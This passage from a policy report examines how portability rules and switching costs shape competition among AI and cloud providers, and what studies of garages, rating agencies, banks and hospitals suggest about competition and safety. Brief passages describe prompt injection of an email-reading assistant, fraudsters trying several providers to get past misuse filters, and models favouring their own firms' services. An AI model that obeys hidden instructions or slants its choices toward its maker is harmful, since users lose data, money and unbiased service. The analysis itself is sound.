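These are all claims by companies that benefited, and none has a comparison group. Aloha and Opera also published their figures within five weeks of the deadline, when many people were seeing the screens for the first time. A large percentage increase in new users can be a small change in market share. If a browser gains 2,000 new users a month in a market of 50 million people, a 250% increase would bring this to 7,000, and the extra 5,000 people would be 0.01% of the market. The Commission's review relies on the companies' growth figures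 and doesn't give market shares before and after the screens appeared.

Better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment with American internet users by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them preferred to keep it. A deployer could learn a lot from a similar trial of another AI model, but two weeks of ordinary use would reveal little about rare, dangerous failures.

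### Leaving a cloud provider

The cloud-switching chapter of the EU Data Act is more relevant to AI deployers because it covers businesses as well as individuals. It has applied since September 2025 to cloud providers of all sizes, with some exceptions. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. Providers of basic computing must help customers achieve similar results on the new service. Other cloud providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a machine-readable format.

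The Data Act also phases out switching charges, including egress fees for moving data out. Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge departing customers only what the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 they can't charge anything for switching, although customers who use two clouds at once may still have to pay for transfers between them. IBM told the CMA that it would follow this timetable for EU customers but would not offer its at-cost rate in the UK, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. IBM's lower charges in the EU therefore seem to be a result of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts.

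The UK first relied on voluntary changes. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) reports that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, with Amazon and Microsoft each taking between 30% and 40%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. At the time the CMA decided to act on banking, bank customers were switching about three times as often.

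The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status, which would let it set binding rules for their cloud services. The CMA's board didn't open investigations into whether to do so, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out. Instead it accepted the changes described in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The two companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer moves even one service, to charge less for transfers between clouds in regular use, and to connect their data centres directly to competitors'.

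Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that by October 2026 both companies had dropped the fees for customers who leave and built their first direct connections, starting with Google. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move software without extra work, and it plans to check again in spring 2027. The Stack quotes an executive at Civo, a smaller cloud provider, who warns that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

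The fee cuts may not lead many customers to move. Suppose a deployer must pay an egress fee of $0.05 per gigabyte to move 100,000 gigabytes, or $5,000 in total. If it also needs $240,000 of engineering work to adapt its software, abolishing the fee reduces the cost of leaving by only about 2%. The CMA expects AI coding tools to reduce the engineering work to some degree, which could matter more than the fee. In March 2026 it said the effect of the companies' changes on customers' choices remained to be seen.

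The voluntary changes also left one of the CMA's main complaints unresolved. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. It would examine these prices and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replied that its products are already open and interoperable. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

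On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud services subject to the binding rules of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). They had not been designated earlier because they serve companies under contracts that make individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore assessed their position directly instead of relying on the usual thresholds. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, businesses depend heavily on both services, proprietary features make leaving difficult, and investment in AI reinforces this.

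Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, so there are no results yet. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects to Google's cloud being left out. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, expects the DMA's rules on switching and portability to apply directly, but notes that few of its other rules were written with cloud services in mind. A separate investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud market is due to finish by May 2027.

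### How far the rules reach AI

These laws reach parts of the AI supply chain, mostly through older services that contain AI or run it.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it reaches in AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Organisations that process personal data | Personal data that people give to chatbots | Business data and a provider's own conclusions |
| DMA | Seven gatekeepers | AI features in designated services; AWS and Azure from June 2027 | AI models and chatbots as a category |
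| Data Act | Cloud providers | Cloud services on which AI runs | Providers' trade secrets |
| UK digital markets rules | Apple and Google, with Microsoft proposed | AI features in Google search | Google's Gemini assistant |

In its April 2026 review, the Commission decided against amending the DMA. Many companies and organisations had asked for a new category for AI models and chatbots, and some wanted a duty to transfer chat histories or even model parameters. Gatekeepers and their allies responded that AI markets are already competitive. The Commission will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, an existing DMA category. OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers, so for now the DMA doesn't require them to make it easier for customers to switch to competitors.

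The DMA may help AI companies that compete with Google. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI services access to the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses. A second set of proceedings concerns Google's duty to share anonymised search data, which may include sharing it with companies whose chatbots search the web. These measures would help new assistants enter the market, but they wouldn't make it easier for a deployer to replace the model inside its product.

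In October 2025, the UK's CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search and search advertising, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer searches with generated text. It excludes the Gemini assistant, although the CMA said it would keep this under review. The CMA's first proposals for Google search included choice screens and data portability.

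ChatGPT is now covered by a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which addresses risks from large online services. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks from ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, and submit to independent audits. But according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not its conversational part. OpenAI's new duties are closer to the audits in Burnat and Davidson's model than to portability, and they apply whether or not users can leave.

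Gahntz lists interoperability and lower cloud switching costs among the policies that promote competition in all or most of the four possible AI markets. But a deployer that can change cloud provider may still depend on a single model developer.

### The security objection

Gatekeepers told the Commission that interoperability is expensive, can harm customers and creates security and privacy problems. The dangers are real, though gatekeepers also have a commercial interest in raising them. Anyone who impersonates a user can obtain years of private records through a portability tool. In 2019 the Oxford researcher James Pavur, with his fiancée's permission, sent requests for her personal data under the GDPR. Of the 83 companies that held data about her, 24% supplied some without checking who was asking. He used the right of access rather than the right to data portability (Article 20), but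 both depend on the same identity checks.

Each transfer also creates another copy to protect, so the chance of a breach grows with the number of companies that hold someone's records. Live access adds the risk that an outside product will act on the user's device as well as read from it. An AI assistant with access to email might follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message and forward private documents or make a payment.

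The laws contain several safeguards. Under the GDPR, a transfer must not harm the rights of other people, such as those who appear in someone's messages. The DMA allows gatekeepers to protect security when they open their systems to outside apps, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The Data Act requires cloud providers to keep data secure throughout a move. Open banking has the strictest checks on recipients, because companies need authorisation from the financial regulator and customers confirm access with their own bank.

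It is hard to decide which security claims are genuine. The Commission hopes that new guidelines will stop gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid their duties. Apple has kept some features out of the EU, such as showing an iPhone's screen on a Mac, saying it can't yet open them to other companies safely. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Apple is being cautious or putting pressure on the regulator. Regulators could help by publishing the number of breaches they trace to these interfaces alongside the take-up figures.

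A gatekeeper could require its own AI assistant and its competitors' to pass the same published security test. An insecure assistant would fail regardless of who made it, and the gatekeeper couldn't hold competitors to a stricter standard. An independent party would have to run the test, since the gatekeeper would otherwise be judging its own product.

### What an AI portability duty would have to cover

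A portability duty for AI would need to protect business customers, whom Article 20 of the GDPR leaves out, and apply to large developers that the DMA doesn't bind. It would also have to distinguish material that belongs to the customer from material that works only with the old provider's model.

| Item | What can move | What the customer must recreate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Messages, files, dates and instructions | The way the assistant uses them |
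| Fine-tuning data | Examples and corrections | The adapted model |
| Evaluation sets | Test questions, expected answers and past failures | The results |
| Agent permissions | The list of allowed accounts, actions and limits | Access keys and approvals |

Conversation history is the easiest to export because it is mostly text. But an assistant may also store a summary of what it has inferred about a user, which Article 20 of the GDPR probably doesn't cover. Many systems also convert documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, to find related passages. Different models encode text differently, so a customer who switches models has to generate the embeddings again from the original text. Businesses would also need to remove other people's personal data that they have no right to pass on.

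Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's examples, such as good replies to complaints. The customer can take the examples to another provider but can't transfer the resulting changes to a different model. Those changes are adjustments to the first model's parameters, and the parameters in the same positions in another model have different functions or may not exist. The customer has to train the new model on the same examples and may get different behaviour. The old model may also have generated some of the examples, and developers' terms often forbid customers to use such output to train competing models. Lawmakers imposing a portability duty would have to specify whether fine-tuning a replacement model counts as training a competing one.

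Evaluation sets matter most for safety because they let a deployer check whether a new model repeats old mistakes. Suppose a bank has 2,000 test questions. Its current model gets 40 wrong, including two about fraud, while another model gets 30 wrong, including 12 about fraud. The second model makes fewer errors overall but more about fraud, where an error could do the most damage. The bank might not notice this if it loses its questions or its record of past failures when it switches providers. It should also keep the questions out of the new provider's training data, since training on the answers would inflate the model's score.

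Agent permissions need the most care when a customer switches providers. An AI agent might be able to read a company's calendar, change its customer records and pay invoices of up to $500. The list of permissions can move to the new provider, but the digital keys that grant access shouldn't be copied, because both agents would then hold the same keys and the old one could keep acting after its contract ended. The old provider should export the list, the customer should approve each item again after testing the new agent, and the services involved should issue new keys and cancel the old ones.

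Deployers can most reliably keep the same behaviour by keeping the same model. A deployer that uses an open-weight model can move it to another cloud, together with any fine-tuning, although it still has to reconnect its software. Moving a closed model would require giving customers or competitors a copy of the developer's parameters, as some respondents to the DMA review suggested, and each copy would be another target for theft.

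## Studies of other industries: does competition lower safety?

Portability rules can make it easier for customers to leave, but studies of these rules don't measure safety. In a few other industries, researchers have measured competition alongside outcomes closer to safety: whether garages pass polluting cars on emissions tests, whether credit ratings predict default, whether banks fail and whether hospital patients die. Competition seems to have made the garages more lenient and some hospitals safer. Economists still disagree about its effect on ratings and banks.

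### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by making the test easier to pass. They earn much more from servicing and repairs than from testing, and drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the next year.

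In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million computerised car tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for neighbourhood, year, and the car's make, model, age and mileage. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, so about one in 80 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times that effect. They estimated that competition caused at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

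A difference in the rules for older and newer cars suggests that garages raised their pass rates by cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which take many miles of driving to become ready again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unready, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made this kind of cheating harder. Each additional competing garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Better mechanics or cars in better condition could also explain higher pass rates in areas with many garages, but they would probably have affected both groups.

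Competition also made no difference to the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Customers' reluctance to switch protected the public in this market. Each additional rival raised pass rates by 0.22 points more at new garages, which had few regular customers, than at established ones.

A comparison with fleet stations is harder to interpret. Police forces, universities and utilities run these stations to test their own vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues stress that nearby garages did not make fleet stations more lenient. But their estimates imply that a fleet station's pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby garage, when it should have stayed the same. Areas with many garages may differ from others in ways the controls missed. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain competition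 caused the higher pass rates.

The state audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, checking each one at least once, and revoked 66 licences. Garages with more rivals still passed more cars during these years, so the audits were not enough to remove the effect of competition. The stricter limit on newer cars apparently did remove it.

### A third credit-rating agency

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The companies that issue bonds pay for most ratings, so investors can use them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers and its own growth. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

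Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, S&P's ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to moving one company in five up a step, such as from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the effect shrank to one company in nine. For individual bonds, which Moody's also rated, the effect was one bond in 17.

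The change in accuracy was larger. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, so they rely on this distinction to limit their risk.

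Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that accuracy depends on future profits. Corporate bonds often last ten or twenty years, so a rating agency can give generous ratings for a long time before anyone can show they were wrong. The agency has a reason to be accurate if a good reputation will bring in profitable business later, and competition makes that business less profitable.

Fitch may instead have grown fastest in industries where defaults were harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by trying to predict defaults from companies' accounts, and found that the accounts were no less informative where Fitch had a large market share. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This casts serious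 doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it bears less directly on the finding about defaults.

Evidence on government debt ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. The study also suggests that closer regulation made agencies less inclined to use generous ratings to win business.

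Becker and Milbourn mention two markets where competition seems to have improved accuracy. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been the only agency rating insurers. The other market is stock analysis, where investors pay indirectly for the recommendations they use and soon find out whether the predictions were right.

### Banks with little to lose

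After the banking crises of the 1930s, many governments restricted competition between banks because they thought it made banks unstable. The economist Michael Keeley provided influential evidence for this view in 1990. As competition increased between the 1950s and the 1970s, American banks had lost much of their franchise value, the present value of their expected future profits. Keeley argued that this loss led them to take more risks in the 1980s, when nearly 100 banks failed in an average year. He also found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured depositors, who evidently thought them safer.

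Suppose a bank's owners can make a loan that has an equal chance of earning them $20 million or bankrupting the bank. If the bank fails, deposit insurance protects the depositors, and the owners lose only their $5 million of capital and the bank's future profits. If the bank has no future profits, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = $7.5 million to the owners. If its future profits are worth $30 million, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × (5 + 30) = −$7.5 million, and they will turn it down.

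In *Banks with Something to Lose* (1996), Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan extended Keeley's analysis to more than 100 American bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. They estimated franchise value by comparing each company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and measured risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. Companies with more franchise value took less risk. They held more capital and spread their lending more widely, although they made risky loans about as often as other banks.

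But weak competition is only one source of franchise value. Demsetz and colleagues point out that banks also earn lasting profits by being efficient or by knowing their borrowers well, and that these sources had become more important by the 1990s. Their results show that banks with more to lose were more careful, but not that a government can make banks careful by protecting them from rivals.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argue in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that concentration can make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals charges more interest on loans, which can lead borrowers to choose riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows $100,000 and can choose between two projects. The safer one has a 90% chance of bringing in $140,000, and the riskier one has a 60% chance of bringing in $155,000. If the chosen project fails, it brings in nothing and the business repays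 nothing. On average, the business makes more from the safer project if the interest is below $10,000, and more from the riskier one if the interest is above that.

| Interest rate | Expected profit from the safer project | Expected profit from the riskier project | Chance of default on the project chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 × (140 − 105) = $31,500 | 0.6 × (155 − 105) = $30,000 | 10% |
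| 15% | 0.9 × (140 − 115) = $22,500 | 0.6 × (155 − 115) = $24,000 | 40% |

At the higher rate, the business chooses the riskier project, although it brings in $93,000 on average, less than it cost. A less competitive loan market therefore quadruples the bank's chance of a loss. But the economists David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that more competition may not make the bank itself safer, because cheaper loans also bring in less interest to cover the remaining defaults.

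Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal tested the argument in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007), using data on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries between 1993 and 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets had a higher estimated probability of failure and lent out a smaller proportion of their assets. The American figures come from a single year, so they can't show whether a bank became riskier as its market became more concentrated.

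Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine examined crises that affected whole banking systems, using data from about 70 countries between 1980 and 1997. Their 2006 article reports that crises were less likely where the largest banks held more of the market. Crises were also less likely in countries whose rules and institutions made it easier for banks to compete, so the first result does not clearly support Keeley. In *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2005), they found that taking those rules into account did not change the result for concentration. They infer that concentration was measuring something other than a lack of competition, possibly the presence of larger banks with more varied loans.

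That inference also weakens Boyd and colleagues' evidence, because they used concentration to measure competition. The two groups' results can both be true, since they measured different things. Large banks with varied loans might help a country avoid a general crisis even if high interest rates make some banks more likely to fail. Later research hasn't settled the matter. In 2016, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that, on average, competition had little effect on stability.

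The banking studies also bear on whether fewer firms are easier to supervise. NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* notes the argument that regulators can monitor large banks more easily, but also the reply that such banks may be too complex to oversee and may take more risks because they expect a government rescue. Beck and colleagues found no evidence that capital rules or other prudential regulations made crises less likely. Supervision may still help, since the written rules may not reflect how well supervisors enforced them.

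### Hospitals and deaths from heart attacks

In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that older Americans who had heart attacks in 1991 were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year in the most concentrated hospital markets than in the least concentrated ones. The study covered patients from 1985 to 1994 whose care Medicare, the public insurance programme, paid for at set prices. Researchers often use heart attacks to measure hospital quality because they are common and often fatal, and because patients usually go to a nearby hospital, which gives hospitals less opportunity to choose healthy patients. A good hospital may attract so many patients that its local market looks concentrated, so Kessler and McClellan measured concentration from where patients would be expected to go, given how far away they lived.

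Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town later studied hospitals in southern California and found the reverse for Medicare patients. More competition for these patients was associated with more deaths, while more competition for patients with managed private insurance was associated with fewer. Medicare may have paid hospitals too little to make its patients worth competing for.

In England, a 2006 reform let patients choose between hospitals, and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared changes in areas with many hospitals and areas with few. After the reform, a hospital market that was 10% less concentrated (measured by HHI) had about 3% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, without higher spending. Critics objected that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital. The reform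 could therefore have reduced these deaths only if competition for other patients led hospitals to improve care generally.

Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani addressed this objection in 2021 by studying English patients who had time to choose a hospital. After the reform, hospitals with more rivals provided worse care for hip and knee replacements, but competition had no effect on heart bypass surgery. The researchers suggest that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee operations at the fixed prices, so they had little reason to attract those patients. The benefit of competition found in heart-attack care therefore does not extend to all hospital care in England.

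An earlier English reform let hospitals negotiate prices during the 1990s with local health authorities and some family doctors, who bought care on patients' behalf. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times fell but deaths from heart attacks rose. The buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates.

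Hospitals can also compete at the expense of other hospitals' patients. Bennett and colleagues describe research finding that American liver-transplant centres with more competitors exaggerated their patients' illness to move them up the waiting list. These exaggerations largely cancelled out, so the overall effect on patients' health was negligible.

### Why the results differ

Competition encourages firms to provide what their customers want and can recognise. Whether this improves safety depends partly on who would be harmed.

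| Case | What the buyer looks for | Who bears most of the harm | Prices | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A pass | People who breathe the air | Fixed | More cars pass |
| Bond ratings | A high rating | Investors | Not fixed | Less accurate ratings, but disputed |
| Banks | High interest on deposits, cheap loans | Deposit insurers and taxpayers | Mostly not fixed | Mixed |
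| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients | Negotiated | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good treatment | Patients | Fixed | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee care |

Drivers can tell how lenient a garage is because they see whether their car passes. Better information for buyers would not have helped. But the buyers of hospital care in England in the 1990s did not want more patients to die, so better information about death rates might have changed what hospitals competed on.

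Fixed prices can strengthen competition's effect on safety, whether good or bad. A firm that can't offer discounts has to attract customers in some other way. A hospital could save more heart-attack patients, while an emissions testing station could pass more cars that should fail. The hip and knee results suggest that firms compete this way only for customers they don't lose money on. If firms can set their own prices, they have less need to offer leniency, but they may cut parts of the service that buyers can't see in order to charge less.

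Inspection matters most where customers benefit from the harmful practice, since they won't report a garage that wrongly passes their own car. It works less well when firms can easily get around it, as the difference between older and newer cars suggests.

Competition doesn't always lead to misconduct, even where customers would reward it. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction. For example, a mechanic may feel little about passing a car that pollutes too much but refuse to pass one with failing brakes. These explanations fit a handful of industries that differ in many other ways, so they are plausible but not established.

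### Bad advice and misuse

None of these studies measured AI safety. If their findings apply to AI, competition between AI providers may reduce some harms and increase others.

An accountancy firm might use a model that answers 10,000 tax questions a year and gets 4% of them wrong. Each error costs the firm $200 in corrections and lost business, so a competing model that gets only 2% wrong would save it $40,000 a year. The firm can compare the models on old questions whose answers it knows, and it has a good reason to switch if the savings exceed the cost. Competition then rewards the more reliable provider, much as it did when telephone customers left a poor network.

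This depends on the firm finding the errors. If wrong answers are discovered only when the tax authority investigates years later, the market is more like the one for bond ratings, and providers may work harder on speed and a confident tone than on accuracy. Deployers might also prefer some errors. A company that uses a model to check its own legal compliance may be happier with one that finds few problems.

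Misuse is more like the emissions tests. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages to pensioners, the victims aren't the provider's customers. Honest customers notice when a misuse filter wrongly refuses their requests, but they don't notice the frauds it prevents. The provider therefore has more reason to loosen the filter when customers can easily switch to a competitor.

The fraudster can also try several providers, so having more providers helps the fraudster even if competition makes none of them more lenient. If each provider independently has a 10% chance of allowing a particular harmful request, the chance that at least one will allow it is 10% with one provider and 41% with five.

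AI providers may be less lenient than the garages because they can also compete on price and capability. Their staff may also react more strongly to a request for help with a weapon than a mechanic does to a dirty exhaust. A provider also risks a scandal, although part of the damage would fall on its rivals, as in the shared-loss model.

Inspection could reduce the advantage of being lenient. A regulator could send every provider the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests, without announcing which were tests, and penalise those whose models helped with the harmful ones. It would have to keep changing the requests, because a provider that recognised them could block only those and leave its filter loose, much as a mechanic can clear a car's fault codes without repairing the car.

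## Measurements of AI markets: how hard it is to switch provider

A customer who changes AI provider may lose almost nothing or have months of work to redo, depending on how they use the model. Researchers have measured what providers charge and which models people use, but they have measured much less of the engineering and testing that switching requires.

### What a customer has to replace

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) describes a gradual loss of choice in AI supply chains, or "reduced optionality". A company that changes model provider may have to retrain and re-evaluate models, adapt core parts of its product and retrain staff. If it also used the provider's analytics or developer tools, it has to replace those too. Some providers' contracts disclaim responsibility for faults and are not negotiable, and a customer with few alternatives can't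 easily insist on better terms. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure these effects.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) says that agents make it even harder to switch provider. A company has to give a coding agent permissions, connect it to the systems that test and release software, and set up credentials and access rules for each tool. It may also have a library of prompts and a set of tests that suit one model's behaviour.

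How hard it is to switch provider depends on whether the customer is a developer who calls a model from an application, a consumer with a long chat history or a company that runs agents.

| | Developer calling a model | Consumer with a long history | Company running agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Rewrite some prompts | Re-enter saved instructions | Reconnect tools and grant access again |
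| Testing | Rerun a set of questions | Try the new assistant | Test whole tasks, including forbidden actions |
| Fine-tuned models and history | Retrain any fine-tuned model | Lose memories that don't transfer | Retrain models and rebuild stored context |
| Contract | Usually pays by use | Usually pays monthly | May have a long commitment |

Companies can easily underestimate how long it takes to test a new model. A company that has 12 agents, tests each on 500 tasks and needs five minutes to check each result would spend 500 hours trying one new model, before fixing any problems the tests reveal. It would spend some of that time even if it stayed with its current provider, because it should repeat many of the tests whenever that provider updates the model.

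### Moving a long conversation

A language model doesn't retain a conversation between requests, so each time the user writes something, the application resends the earlier conversation and the model must process it before answering. Providers reduce this work by caching, which means storing the results of processing a text and reusing them when the next request begins with the same text. They charge much less for cached text because it costs them much less to handle.

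Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured how much time a cache saves on a small model running on a laptop. For a conversation of 65,536 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), a request took 48 seconds without a cache and 0.2 seconds with one.

They then measured what it would cost a customer to move a conversation to another provider. They sent the same conversation histories to a DeepSeek model, which had already cached them, and to a Qwen model from Alibaba, which had not. They put a unique marker in every sentence so that Qwen couldn't reuse text from an earlier test, and repeated the comparison 20 times at each conversation length.

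| Length of history | New provider's charge against the old provider's cached charge | Against the old provider's uncached charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% higher | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% higher | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% higher | 44.2% lower |

Suppose DeepSeek charges one cent for a request with a cached history of 200,000 tokens. Qwen would charge about 26 cents for the same request, but DeepSeek would charge about 47 cents without the cache. A customer who switches loses a large discount but doesn't pay the new provider a penalty, which is why Lu and colleagues call the premium the value of the incumbent's cache.

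The premium grows with the length of the conversation because both providers charge the full rate for the new question and the answer. In a short conversation, these make up a larger share of DeepSeek's bill, so the discount has less effect. Qwen also splits the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens, which raises its charge.

Moving costs little money, even though the percentages are large. At Qwen's price of 0.8 yuan per million uncached tokens, sending the longest history costs about three US cents. At the $5 per million that Taboga lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, sending 200,000 tokens would cost $1, so a company with 10,000 such conversations in progress would pay $10,000 to move them all. It would pay this only once, because the new provider caches the text too. A customer who stays also pays the uncached price whenever the old provider clears its cache.

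The premium also depends on the size of the old provider's discount for cached text. DeepSeek charges 2% of its normal input price for cached text, while Qwen charges 12.5%. A customer who moved to a provider with the same prices could therefore pay up to 50 times as much for the first request as they would have paid by staying with DeepSeek, or up to eight times as much if they left Qwen. A provider could make leaving more expensive by offering a bigger discount, and a regulator would find it hard to object because customers benefit from the discount.

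Lu and colleagues propose a discount that customers could take to a new provider. If that provider charged 10% less for each round of a conversation than for the round after it, moving a ten-round history would cost 35% less. No provider offers such a discount, and the new provider would need proof of how old each part of the history was. Lu and colleagues had to assume a fixed migration cost of 1.25% of the uncached charge, so their measurements cover the bill for tokens but leave out prompts, testing and staff time.

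### What a chatbot knows about its user

For a consumer, the main loss from switching may be an assistant that has learned their preferences. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much this knowledge is worth. They used about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how much people's preferences for accuracy, length, tables and other features vary. They then predicted which answers users with different preferences would choose.

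Several ways of choosing answers were compared with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model for the average user in the sample. Choosing among ten models' answers based on the question alone would win 54% of comparisons. Also considering the user's tastes would raise this to 65%. But on a smaller set of 100 questions, telling Gemini what the user liked won 68%.

A new provider could therefore reproduce much of this benefit from a few sentences of text, or learn from the user directly. In a simulation, 40 comparisons between pairs of answers provided 58% of the benefit of knowing the user's tastes. However, these results concern taste, and a description of someone's favourite style can't replace two years of notes about an illness or a building project. The result may also depend heavily on one feature, because how users value links accounted for 42% of the gain from telling the model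 their preferences.

To move what an assistant remembers to another provider, a user first has to get that information out. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, ChatGPT showed a summary of what it remembered and hid the individual entries by default. The file that users can download from OpenAI doesn't appear to contain those entries either, according to the paper. It describes Anthropic's Claude as relying mainly on files and instructions that users manage themselves, which would be easier to copy.

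If the old assistant has no export feature, a user can ask it to write down what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one. This should work reasonably well for preferences, but the old assistant may leave things out or get them wrong, and the user has no complete record to check the answer against. A memory-import feature that relies on such a summary would have the same weakness.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching can also be psychologically hard for people who have told a chatbot about their relationships or how they cope with stress. It predicts that chatbots' memory of their users will help leading firms keep customers, and that letting users take this memory to another provider will weaken the effect. This hypothesis deserves testing because people who confide in a chatbot may be the most vulnerable to careless advice.

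### Agents and the code they write

Companies that run agents can avoid some of the work of reconnecting tools by using a shared protocol. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Without a shared protocol, a company with three models and ten tools might need 30 separate connections. If every model and tool supports the same protocol, the company needs only 13 implementations, and a fourth model adds one more instead of ten.

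But Taboga counts configuring MCP itself as a switching cost. The protocol lets a new agent communicate with a company's payment system, for example, but doesn't show that the company can trust the agent to make payments.

As they work, agents can also create new obstacles to switching provider. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 kinds of programming task that need an outside service, such as storing files or sending messages. Ten of the models came from companies that sell these services or have close ties to one that does, as OpenAI has with Microsoft. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, were controls. If a Google model chose Google's storage only because it is popular or suits the task, the controls should choose it about as often. The paper therefore measured how much more often each of the ten models chose its own company's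 or partner's services than the controls did.

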